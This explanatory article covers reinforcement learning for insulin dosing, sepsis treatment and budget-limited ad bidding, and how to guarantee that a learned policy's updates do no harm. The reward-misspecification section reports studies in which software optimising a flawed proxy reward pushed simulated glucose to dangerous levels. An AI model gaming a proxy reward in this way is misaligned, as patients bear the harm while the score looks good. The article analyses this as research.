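# Reinforcement learning in diabetes care, sepsis treatment and budget-constrained ad bidding, and the case for safety guarantees before deployment

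## How a learned policy is changed, and what makes a change bad

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns a rule for making a series of decisions, guided by numerical rewards. Each decision changes the situation in which the software makes the next one, whereas much of machine learning answers one question at a time, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, list games, robot control and finance among the uses of reinforcement learning, and argue that it suits medicine because treatment also usually involves many decisions.

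Reinforcement learning has medical uses in diabetes and sepsis. A person with type 1 diabetes has to work out how much insulin to inject before each meal. In sepsis, an infection makes the organs fail, and doctors must keep choosing doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A commercial use is online advertising, where an advertiser with a fixed budget bids at auction for impressions, each a single showing of an advertisement to one viewer. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) name all three applications in the first sentence of the introduction to *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, and require that in each a newly learned rule do no worse than the practice it replaces.

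### States, actions, rewards

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with high blood pressure once a month. At each visit, the doctor knows the patient's latest reading, her current dose and whether she has felt dizzy. These facts make up the *state*. The *actions* are raising the dose, lowering it or leaving it alone. A month with her pressure in the target range earns one point, and a fall from dizziness loses five. These points are the *rewards*, and their sum over the year is the *return*, though some researchers give later rewards somewhat less weight. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in every state, or with what probability to take each one. For example, a policy might include "Raise the dose if the reading is above 140 and she is not dizzy." The way an experienced doctor chooses doses is also a policy, even if the doctor could never write it down.

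The points assigned to each outcome can change which policy scores higher. An aggressive doctor who keeps the patient in range for nine months, with one fall, gets a return of 4. A cautious one who manages six months and no falls gets 6. If the penalty for a fall is two points instead of five, the aggressive doctor scores higher, 7 to 6, though nothing about the patient has changed. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn of this problem in intensive care, where software rewarded only for hitting blood-pressure targets may learn to give too much vasopressor and do long-term harm.

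How does the software get from rewards to a policy? The most widely used recipes include Q-learning, which Yu and colleagues set out. For each pair of state and action the software keeps an estimate of the return still to come. After every step it compares that estimate with the reward it has just received plus the best estimate for the state that followed, and moves the old figure part of the way:

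new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + best next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose the estimated value of raising the dose in some state is 5.0, the reward for the month is 1.0, and the best estimate for the next state is 6.0. The reward and the next state's estimate add up to 7.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the original estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.2.

A small change in an estimate can abruptly change treatment, because the policy picks whichever action has the highest estimate. If the estimate for leaving the dose alone is 5.1, the recommendation flips for every patient in that state when the estimate for changing the dose crosses 5.1. When a neural network supplies the estimates, one adjustment can also shift them for many states at once.

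An *update* replaces the policy in use with a new one learned from data. The policy does not have to be updated every time the estimates are adjusted; a hospital could let software learn for a year before adopting a new policy. Updates can also happen without software. Bastani (2014), in *Model-Free Intelligent Diabetes Management Using Machine Learning*, calls the insulin formula a doctor prescribes a treatment policy, and estimates that a visit every three to six months means two to four policy updates a year.

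### Learning on live cases, from records, or as an adviser

A learner that works by trial and error has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. The usual method is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, had their bidding software choose at random nine times in ten at first, then reduced that to one in twenty. Random choices do no harm in a simulator or a replay of old auctions, but in a live auction they spend real money, and on a ward they determine the dose a patient receives.

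Learning from stored records avoids that. The software studies decisions that people or older systems have already made, and the policy those decisions followed is called the *behaviour policy*. Q-learning can do this because it can estimate the value of a policy other than the one that produced the data. No patient is put at risk while the software learns, but patients do face risk once someone adopts the learned policy. Records also contain outcomes only for the treatments doctors chose, not for the alternatives. In the standard example of how this can mislead, from Gottesman and colleagues, severely ill septic patients may get fluids earlier and still do worse, so a careless analyst concludes that early fluids are harmful.

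A third arrangement has the software advise and a person decide. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this with 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin and a screen of recommendations, some of which the researchers had deliberately made dangerous. They asked each doctor whether to stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The share of unsafe doses caught is higher if it includes those for which doctors asked for a senior opinion.

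Doctors can also do better than the advice they get. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave US critical care physicians imperfect recommendations on difficult sepsis cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. This comparison doesn't show whether the advice helped, because it doesn't include doctors working alone. It does suggest measuring how doctors and the software perform together before and after an update, since better recommendations could still lead to worse decisions if doctors stopped questioning them.

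### What counts as a bad update

For Chandak and colleagues, safety means that an update "should not reduce the performance of an existing system", and they give a doctor's initial prescription as an example of such a system. Performance here means expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. An episode is one complete run, such as a day of treatment. A *bad update* is one that leaves the system with a lower expected return than the policy it replaced.

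Nobody can promise that this will never happen when the data are limited and noisy, so the requirement comes with a probability attached:

Pr(performance of the policy chosen ≥ performance of the existing policy) ≥ 1 − α

The user picks α, the tolerated chance of a bad update, which Chandak and colleagues set to 5% in their experiments. The chance comes from the data, because a different batch of records would have led the same algorithm to a different policy. With α at 5%, no more than five batches in a hundred should lead to a policy worse than the existing one. Both policies are judged on their future performance, which matters a lot if patients or markets are changing.

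This standard is modest and relative to existing practice, so a poor replacement passes if the existing practice is also poor. As Chandak and colleagues point out, an algorithm that never changes anything always passes, but it never helps anybody. The use of an average is more troubling. If an update raises the return by one point for each of 90 patients and lowers it by five points for each of the other 10, the average rises by 0.4 points. The update is therefore not bad by this definition, even though ten people are much worse off. Preventing this requires giving the harm more weight in the reward or setting a separate limit on it.

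### Three citations, three kinds of evidence

Chandak and colleagues cite one work for each of the three applications, which they introduce as real-world problems to which researchers had applied reinforcement learning. The cited works differ greatly in how close they came to real-world conditions.

For diabetes they cite Bastani's master's thesis at the University of Alberta, which tested its methods only on twenty simulated patients. For sepsis they cite Saria (2018), *Individualized sepsis treatment using reinforcement learning*, a short piece in *Nature Medicine* about learning treatment strategies from two large databases of intensive care records. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), in the same issue, presented the system behind that piece, the AI Clinician. It also evaluated the system using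 patient records, and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the system would have recommended. The system's developers have since shown its output to off-duty doctors and registered a bedside study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, with a planned 64 participants. The registry lists the study as not yet enrolling.

Only the bidding paper reports use in practice. Wu and colleagues, all at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, write that their framework already runs in industry-scale advertising systems. Their published results, however, come from replaying logs of past auctions, so the only evidence for the deployment is their own statement.

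These applications are grouped together because much is at stake in them, and the grouping is not evidence that a learned policy had done harm. Chandak and colleagues ran their own experiments on a diabetes simulator and an artificial recommender system, and they ask readers to be careful when quoting the results.

### Judging one policy by another's records

Before an update, the *candidate policy* has usually not been used to treat anyone, and the records come from the behaviour policy. *Importance sampling* estimates the candidate's performance from those records by giving more weight to cases that would have been more common under the candidate policy.

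Suppose a clinic has treated ten patients under a behaviour policy that gives a high dose of a drug with probability 0.2 and a low dose otherwise. A candidate policy would give the high dose with probability 0.8. Two patients got the high dose and one of them did well; eight got the low dose and six did well. Each patient's weight is the probability of the dose they received under the candidate policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy.

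| Dose | Patients | Did well | Weight of each | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 4 |
| Low | 8 | 6 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 1.5 |

The weighted successes add up to 5.5, and dividing by ten patients gives an estimated success rate of 0.55 for the candidate policy. Under the existing policy, seven of the ten did well, a rate of 0.70. The candidate looks worse, so the clinic should keep its existing policy.

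If the other high-dose patient had also done well, the estimate would have jumped to 0.95 while the existing policy's record rose only to 0.80, and the candidate would have looked like a clear improvement. If neither high-dose patient had done well, the estimate would have been 0.15. One patient's outcome can therefore change which policy looks better. The effective sample size is about three, meaning that with these weights the ten patients provide about as much information as three equally weighted ones.

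The arithmetic is correct, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many batches of ten. But the estimate from any single batch can be absurd. If chance had put three patients on the high dose instead of two, and all ten had done well, the estimated success rate would be 137.5%.

The problem gets worse when decisions come in sequence, because their weights multiply. Three high doses in a row carry a weight of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and three low ones a weight of 1/64. After ten high doses the weight passes a million, so a single history can outweigh all the others. Chandak and colleagues, who use a version of the method that weights each reward by the decisions leading up to it, list its high variance among the limitations of their work. This is why careful tests require a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, and not just the estimate, to exceed the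 baseline.

Importance sampling also requires that the behaviour policy had some chance of choosing every action. If the clinic had never used the high dose, no weighting of its records could show what that dose does. Researchers also need to know the probability of each choice. A company can program its bidding software to choose partly at random and store the probabilities. Doctors don't record how likely they were to prescribe a particular dose, so researchers have to estimate this from the records. Chandak and colleagues warn that this can introduce bias and let more bad updates through.

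### What the three settings share

In all three settings, decisions are made in sequence and the results come late. A person with diabetes injects insulin several times a day. Too much can cause hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, within hours, while the damage from persistently high sugar takes two to ten years to appear, according to Bastani. In sepsis, the most important outcome, survival, is known only after many doses. Wu and colleagues' bidding software adjusts its bids every fifteen minutes, 96 times a day, and overspending in the morning looks like success until the budget runs out and other bidders win better impressions.

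Each setting also has an acceptable existing practice, so it is reasonable to reject an update. In diabetes and bidding, that practice can be a written formula. Sepsis is harder because, as Gottesman and colleagues note, clinicians differ widely in how they manage it. A baseline drawn from hospital records therefore blends the habits of many doctors, and a new policy could do better than that blend but worse than the best of them.

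## Insulin doses before meals, learned from a patient's records

In diabetes, an update must match existing practice, which is a short dosing formula that a doctor fits to each patient with two numbers. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin because their immune system has destroyed the cells in the pancreas that make it. Insulin is the hormone that lets muscle and fat cells take up glucose from the blood. Without insulin, glucose builds up in the blood, and the body, unable to use it, breaks down its own fat uncontrollably. Patients who get no insulin die within days to weeks, according to Bastani.

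Injected insulin comes in two forms. *Basal* insulin works slowly in the background, from a long-acting injection or from a pump that delivers a little at a time. *Bolus* insulin acts fast, and the patient takes it before a meal to deal with the glucose the food will release. The formula gives the size of the bolus:

dose = carbohydrate / CR + (blood glucose − target) / CF

CR, the carbohydrate ratio, is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. CF, the correction factor, is how far one unit lowers blood glucose, in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). For example, a patient might have a CR of 10, a CF of 20 and a target of 108 mg/dL. If her glucose is at 108 before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, she injects 6 units to cover the food. If it is at 148, she injects 2 more units to bring it down to 108.

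The patient keeps a diary of readings, meals and injections, and the doctor uses it to revise CR and CF. Bastani tried having software make those revisions, and also tried having it drop the formula and learn doses directly.

### What a wrong ratio does

Suppose an update changes this patient's CR from 10 to 7. Her dose for the 60-gram meal rises from 6 units to about 8.6. If 6 units would have brought her back to 108 mg/dL after eating, the extra 2.6 units would lower her glucose by about another 51 mg/dL, to 57. This linear rule is rough because the body reacts to falling glucose, but the dosing error grows with the size of the meal, and for 90 grams the same rule gives 31 mg/dL.

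Hypoglycaemia begins below about 72 mg/dL. The brain depends on glucose, so at 57 the patient may become confused, weak or drowsy, and her vision may blur. She may also sweat and tremble as her body acts to raise her glucose. A sudden, deeper fall can cause unconsciousness or a seizure and, in rare cases, permanent brain damage or death. Fast-acting insulin has most of its effect in the first four hours, so all this can happen before the next meal.

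An equally large error in the other direction would leave her at about 159 mg/dL, and she would probably feel nothing. If her glucose stayed high for years, it could damage her nerves, kidneys and eyes and raise her risk of heart disease. But the high readings would appear in her diary long before that, and her doctor could correct the dose.

Low values of CR are more dangerous than high ones because the formula divides the meal's carbohydrates by CR. For 60 grams, lowering CR from 10 to 7 adds 2.6 units to the dose, while raising it from 10 to 13 removes only 1.4. Bastani scored about 1,600 combinations of CR and CF on one simulated patient and found "sharp cliffs" at the low end. Values of CR between 4 and 7 scored around 19, close to the best possible, but a CR of 2 scored below 2. An algorithm searching for the best setting for that patient would be working close to settings that score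 very badly.

### Bastani's twenty simulated patients

Bastani ran these experiments on UVA/Padova, a commercial simulator developed by researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova. It uses equations to model how glucose and insulin move through the body, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal trials in early tests of diabetes treatments. Bastani simulated ten adolescents and ten adults, who ate three meals a day with roughly 40, 50 and 70 grams of carbohydrate. The software controlled only the bolus, while basal insulin ran at the optimal rates the simulator's makers supply for each patient.

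The state was the current glucose reading and the size of the coming meal, with a few additions in some versions. The action was a dose of insulin. The reward came from a score that peaked at 108 mg/dL, fell linearly above 144 and dropped exponentially below 72. Bastani devised this score because A1C, the standard laboratory measure, reflects average glucose over two to three months, so a patient whose highs and lows cancel out can have a normal A1C and still pass out repeatedly.

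One method, Sarsa, works like Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action it takes next rather than the best one available. It learned doses from scratch and came close to the optimal policy, but even the best version needed more than six years of simulated life, which Bastani considered impractical. Sarsa also had to try doses other than the one that looked best. Bastani kept these close to that dose, within 4 units in the version that performed best. For a patient with a CF of 20, 4 units too many would lower blood sugar by a further 80 mg/dL.

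Another method, called actor-critic, saved years of trial and error by building in what doctors already knew. It kept the bolus formula, adjusted only CR and CF, and started from a rule of thumb based on body weight. On one simulated patient, the first version took about 1,000 meals, or eleven months, to get close to the best settings, and blood sugar control was poor for the first 500. An improved version took about 200 meals, a little over two months.

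Bastani judged both of these methods against the simulator's own optimal settings. The thesis also compares a different method with an expert diabetologist. That method used supervised learning, which means it learned from examples labelled with the right answers. It predicted the best CR and CF from nine days of readings and a patient's age and weight. After four rounds, or 36 days, its settings performed about as well as the diabetologist's when both had the correct basal rates. However, it had trained on 2,700 simulated days from each of the other patients, many under random settings that would be too dangerous to try on people. Its training also used those patients' best CR and CF, which clinics don't know.

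The supervised method also produced a bad update for simulated patient 17, whose best CR was 22. Starting from 30, the software predicted a CR of about 7. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, that raises the dose from 2 units to 8.6, when the right dose is 2.7. Across all patients, only 52% of single updates brought CR closer to its best value. Bastani's remedy was to apply only 70% of any decrease in CR. That would have lowered patient 17's CR to about 14, which still makes the dose more than 50% too high.

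Later work in the same simulator reported better control. Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, used an actor-critic method to adjust both the basal rate and CR. With uncertain meal sizes, their simulated patients spent 95.66% of the time in the normal range and 0.27% in hypoglycaemia. That is an average of about four minutes of hypoglycaemia a day, but the same average could come from a single episode of nearly an hour every fortnight.

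Such results may not carry over to real patients. The simulator Bastani used had no symptoms of hypoglycaemia, whereas real patients can eat sugar when they feel a low coming. Once simulated glucose fell very low, neither food nor insulin had any effect. Bastani therefore stopped the run below 36 mg/dL and restarted it, as if a specialist had stepped in, but a real patient can't be reset after a severe low.

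The commercial simulator's code is also closed, but an open-source program called simglucose approximates its 2008 version. *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a tutorial for the Seldonian Toolkit, uses simglucose. The toolkit is a software library of algorithms that limit the chance of harms the user has specified. The toolkit's developers call simglucose imperfect. They found that many of its thirty virtual patients reached impossible glucose levels within hours under every reasonable pair of CR and CF, so they chose a less volatile adult. That adult's results depended strongly on CF and only weakly on CR, whereas CR mattered far more for the patient whose settings Bastani mapped. A change in settings that is safe for one patient may therefore be dangerous for another. Success in either simulator is a reason to run trials in people but cannot replace them.

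### Putting a price on low glucose

A reward for insulin dosing has to count a low reading as worse than an equally high one. The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial does this with different powers on the two sides of the target. If *d* is the distance from 108 mg/dL, the penalty is

below target: 0.000000015 × *d*⁵

above target: 0.00016 × *d*²

| Distance from 108 mg/dL | Penalty if below | Penalty if above |
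|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.016 |
| 22 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 54 | 6.9 | 0.47 |
| 72 | 29 | 0.83 |

Close to the target, a high reading is penalized slightly more than a low one, which is reasonable because 98 mg/dL is a healthy level. The two penalties are equal at a distance of about 22, and at 54 the penalty for the low reading is nearly fifteen times as large.

The fifth power appears in the tutorial's code but is missing from its printed formula. Anyone who programmed the formula as printed would get a penalty of less than a millionth for a reading of 54 mg/dL. Only high glucose would then matter, so the software would learn to give too much insulin.

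Even the correct version only penalizes hypoglycaemia and does not rule it out. The tutorial averages the penalty over a day of readings taken every three minutes. A policy that keeps a patient at 162 mg/dL all day has an average penalty of 0.47. One that holds her at 108 except for one hour at 54 has an average penalty of 0.29, so it scores better, although it puts her in danger every day. A larger penalty for hypoglycaemia would reverse this ranking, but some policy with shorter or rarer lows would still score better than the one that keeps her at 162.

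A small set of records may contain no severe lows, so the penalty for them may never be applied. Suppose a candidate policy causes a severe low on one day in twenty, independently from day to day. Ten days of records under that policy have a 60% chance of containing no such day, in which case the policy looks safe however large the penalty is. It would take 59 days of records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

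An algorithm that searches for the highest score makes this worse, because it favours settings that scored well by luck. This happened in the tutorial when an algorithm was used to narrow a doctor's initial range of CR and CF. It kept shrinking the range until only a few days of data were left inside, and penalising small ranges did not fully solve the problem. The new range was eventually fixed at a third of the original area.

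One way to address the safety problem is to score hypoglycaemia separately. However much the new settings improve overall glucose control, they must be shown, with high confidence, to do no worse on that score than the doctor's initial range. Researchers tested this approach on simulated insulin dosing in 2019.

### When the reward measures the wrong thing

More data would not fix a mistaken reward. Two groups have studied this problem in extensions of the UVA/Padova simulator and made opposite choices about what the reward should have measured.

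Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained software that chose an insulin dose every five minutes. They rewarded it only for reducing a medical measure of risk, then asked what the treatment would cost a patient with little money. Larger neural networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia more than smaller ones but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, their treatment was more expensive overall. This counts as a failure only if one accepts cost as the true goal, and many patients would happily pay more for a lower risk.

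The medical failure came when Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the roles in *Correlated Proxies*, making the patient's health the true goal and giving the software a reward that put too much weight on saving money on insulin. Training started from a policy that imitated a standard insulin controller. That policy scored −72,600 on the health measure, where scores closer to zero are better. After training on the mistaken reward, the score was −599,000, about eight times as bad. Software trained directly on the health measure scored −43,400, so the starting policy could have been improved.

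The mistaken reward would not have looked suspicious beforehand. Under the original policy, it rose and fell with the health measure, and the two stopped moving together only after training had pushed glucose to levels that the original policy rarely produced. The update would have passed a test that used the same reward. This experiment can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose their training settings to make sure that one would occur.

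They also tested ways of preventing it. Penalising the software for departing from the original policy's usual combinations of glucose level and dose worked much better than penalising it for choosing doses that differ from those the original policy would give in the same situation. The first penalty gave a health score of −47,600. The second brought the score back to −73,400 at best, slightly worse than making no update. Giving a little less insulin each time is a small change in dose, but the shortfall adds up until glucose is far outside the healthy range.

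## Trials of learned insulin dosing in people

Researchers have run patient trials of at least three insulin policies learned by reinforcement learning. Two had no comparison group, and the third appears to be unpublished. A larger randomised trial of 149 patients tested software that had learned dosing by a different method.

### Sixteen hospital patients

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that chooses insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and many patients eventually need injections. The researchers first used the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai to train a neural network to predict a patient's next glucose reading from the patient's history and insulin doses. A second network then learned to choose doses by trial and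 error on this *patient model* instead of on real people.

The patient model's predictions were off by 38 mg/dL on average, so a patient with a predicted reading of 100 mg/dL could easily be at 62, which is hypoglycaemia. The reward was also flawed because it gave every reading below 70 mg/dL the lowest possible score, −1, so a reading of 35 was penalised no more than one of 65. As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for doses that differed from those the doctors had given, and the software's doses differed from the doctors' by about 1.1 units on average.

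Next, three specialists set reference doses for 40 past patients. The software's doses differed from theirs by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. No patient received the software's doses, so the comparison measured only agreement with the specialists.

In 2022, sixteen patients at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai received insulin doses recommended by a learned system for up to five days. Doctors reviewed the doses twice a day and accepted 90.2% of them. *Time in range*, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last. Time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycemia, meaning a reading below 40 mg/dL or a low that required someone else's help.

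The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this improvement came from the software. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, ate standard meals and had their doses reviewed every day. Wang and colleagues based their sample size on the assumption that clinicians adjusting insulin would lower mean glucose by about 45 mg/dL, from just under 200. In the trial, it fell by about that much, from 200 to 155 mg/dL.

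### A larger trial of software that imitates doctors

An overlapping team ran a stronger trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals to have their insulin doses set by software or by physicians for five days. Doctors confirmed the doses recommended by the software, called iNCDSS, each morning. The physicians in the other group were senior, with more than ten years' experience in the specialty. Time in range averaged 76.4% with the software and 73.6% under the physicians.

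Ying and colleagues aimed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at six percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. They estimated that the software was 2.7 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. The lower end of that interval is within the margin, so the software met the criterion for non-inferiority.

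Chandak and colleagues' definition of a safe update allows no such margin. By that stricter standard the trial is inconclusive, because the interval includes differences that would leave patients worse off than with the physicians' dosing.

Hypoglycaemia was about equally common in the two groups. Patients spent 3.3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL with the software and 3.1% under the physicians, and nobody in either group had a severe episode.

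The dosing rule in iNCDSS came from supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Ying and colleagues cite Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, for how the system works. The best model in that paper was XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees into one prediction. Chen and colleagues fitted it to 38,406 insulin doses from the records of 3,275 patients. The model learned to predict the recorded doses and received no reward based on the patient's glucose afterwards.

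Software that imitates good doctors should do about as well as they do, and in this trial it did. The result is weak evidence about a policy that searches for doses doctors would not have chosen. The imitation system is easy to confuse with RL-DITR because Zhongshan Hospital tested both in 2022. In a pilot of the imitation system with 23 patients and no comparison group, typical daily glucose fell from about 204 mg/dL to 142 over a week, a bigger drop than with RL-DITR.

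### Type 1 diabetes at home

Adnan Jafar and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal let patients with type 1 diabetes use learned doses in daily life. Syfrah (2021), a listing of clinical trials, describes a single group of 15 adults who injected insulin several times a day and used a phone app for four months. The app calculated their basal and mealtime doses. It also accounted for high-fat meals and exercise after meals, which the standard bolus formula ignores. A high-fat meal often requires more insulin than other meals with the same amount of carbohydrate. Exercise has the opposite effect because working muscles take up glucose, so the usual dose can cause low blood sugar.

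Reinforcement learning adjusted each person's dosing settings every week. That allows about sixteen updates over four months, compared with the two to four a year that Bastani estimated for doctor visits. The listing does not mention a doctor approving each change, though patients gave their own injections and could decline any dose.

The two main measures were how far glucose rose and how much time patients spent below 70 mg/dL in the five hours after a high-fat meal or exercise. The researchers planned to compare the last month with the first. This comparison cannot separate what the algorithm learned from what the patients learned during four months of watching their glucose sensors. The review *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* classes this kind of dosing as an emerging research tool, not an established part of routine care.

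The University of Virginia's AIDANET system controls an insulin pump directly, using a phone app linked to the pump and a glucose sensor. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a new component, BPS_RL (BPS stands for "bolus priming system"), trained by reinforcement learning. It is meant to deliver insulin without any input from the user, particularly around meals.

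ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists a randomised trial of this component with 16 planned participants. They use the existing system at home for a week, then spend three days and two nights at a hotel. There they use the old and new versions for 18 hours each, and half start with the new one. Everyone then uses the new version at home for a week with remote monitoring. Only the hotel stay compares the versions in random order, and it provides just 12 patient-days on the new component across all 16 people.

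CenterWatch's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, last updated in May 2025, lists the trial's expected completion date as the end of July 2025. No results seem to have been published since. Marc Breton of the university spoke about AIDANET at a conference in March 2026, but Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026) reports no findings about BPS_RL from his talk. The main result it reports comes from another trial, in which 34 people spent one week on fully automatic AIDANET and one on their usual pump system. Their mean glucose on AIDANET was no worse than on their usual system, within a margin of 10 mg/dL, even though they did not request insulin for meals.

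Tundra Space's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* lists 50 planned participants and dates from May 2026 to April 2027 for a larger follow-on trial of bolus priming. UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* gives the expected duration for volunteers as about nine weeks, mostly at home. The listing refers to "AI learning of meal patterns", which may or may not mean reinforcement learning.

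Completed randomised trials of reinforcement learning are hard to find. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports a literature search up to July 2026 that found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing, including Ying and colleagues'. The review groups the systems as decision support, adaptive dose calculators, conversational software, neural-network controllers and pumps that respond to exercise, with no category for reinforcement learning. Its criteria exclude single-group trials such as those of RL-DITR and the McGill app.

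Other recent trials used different methods. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) tested software that revises probability estimates as a patient's data arrive. Their randomised trial studied adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin several times a day. UVA School of Medicine's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026) reports a six-month trial in which 72 people with automated pumps could first try out decisions on a simulated copy of themselves. Their time in range rose from 72% to 77%. The school does not describe that system as reinforcement learning.

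### How the researchers limited the risk

The Shanghai and Virginia reinforcement learning systems were both run in simulation before patients used them. RL-DITR was trained using its patient model, and the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the Virginia trial partly on the basis of a computer simulation of BPS_RL. Simulation can rule out policies that fail on simulated patients but, as with Bastani's methods, success in simulation may not carry over to real patients.

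Tight limits on doses can also protect patients, but RL-DITR could choose any dose from 1 to 40 units, and 40 units could kill a patient who needs 6. The penalty for departing from doctors' doses must have done far more to keep patients safe, although it discourages unusual doses without forbidding them.

Rodrigues and colleagues describe a version of AIDANET that stayed much closer to its baseline. They replaced the system's original controller with a small neural network that imitates it. On past data, the two controllers' doses differed by less than 0.032 units in 99% of cases and never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Six adults then used the new version for a week and spent 1.6% of their time below 70 mg/dL. Copying an existing controller so closely makes a bad update unlikely but leaves little room for improvement.

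In both Shanghai trials, doctors made the final decision on each dose. They rejected about one in ten of RL-DITR's recommendations and 8 of iNCDSS's 760. Nobody knows what the rejected doses would have done, so the trials measured software and doctors working together. A high acceptance rate could mean that the doses were good or that the doctors had stopped checking them carefully. In Festor and colleagues' mock ward, doctors would have allowed 17% of deliberately unsafe doses.

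An automatic pump gives insulin too often for a doctor to approve each dose, so the Virginia researchers rely on supervision. Staff watch participants at the hotel before anyone takes the new component home. Each participant must also have a companion who lives with them or within about half an hour and knows how to respond to severely low glucose. People who have had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year cannot take part.

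Researchers can also freeze the policy so that every patient in a trial gets the same one. Wang and colleagues report a single version number for RL-DITR throughout their clinical tests and describe no retraining on the trial patients. Their results therefore apply to one fixed policy, which another hospital could copy. The McGill app instead changed every week and became different for each person. A trial like that tests the updating method, and even a good average result would not guarantee that the next update is safe for a particular patient.

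### What it means that nobody had a severe low

A trial with no severe lows is more reassuring if it is larger. If each patient has a probability *p* of a severe episode during the trial, the chance that all *n* patients avoid one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no episodes. For all but the smallest trials, that risk is close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

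For RL-DITR's 16 patients, the limit is 3/16, or about 19% (17% by the exact formula). The trial therefore doesn't rule out that the policy causes a severe low in one patient in six within five days. For the 75 patients who had iNCDSS, the limit is 4%.

The same rule works for days of treatment instead of patients, so it can give the limit as a yearly rate. The table assumes that everyone stayed for five days and that the risk was the same every day. Its last two rows are hypothetical.

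| Patients with no severe low | Upper limit on risk per patient over five days | Patient-days | Upper limit on severe lows per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (RL-DITR) | 19% | 80 | 14 |
| 75 (iNCDSS) | 4% | 375 | 3 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,500 | 0.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15,000 | 0.07 |

There is no reason to think either system is as dangerous as its limit. But severe lows could be far too frequent for a lifelong treatment and still not occur in a trial of this size.

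A small trial can still reveal a very dangerous policy. If each patient had a one-in-five chance of severe hypoglycemia, there would be only a 3% chance that all 16 patients avoided it. Small trials are also better suited to measuring common outcomes such as time in range, because a sensor provides hundreds of readings per patient.

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the risk under the new policy alone, but an update is bad if it does worse than existing practice. Showing a difference in rare events takes many more people. If one patient in a hundred has an episode of severe low blood sugar under doctors' dosing, and new software doubles that rate, a randomised trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

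The count of severe episodes may also be too low. Ying and colleagues counted them from blood samples taken before meals and at bedtime, and from episodes in which a patient needed help, so a deep overnight low that woke nobody would have been missed. The patients also wore sensors that recorded glucose through the night. A quarter of those on iNCDSS spent at least 0.4% of the time below 54 mg/dL, or about half an hour over the five days, and the figure for the physicians' patients was slightly higher.

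These limits also do not carry over to people unlike the participants. Ying and colleagues excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and both Shanghai trials took place on specialist wards with standard meals. A person at home may skip a meal after injecting, or go for a long run, with no doctor to check the next dose.

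## The AI Clinician for sepsis

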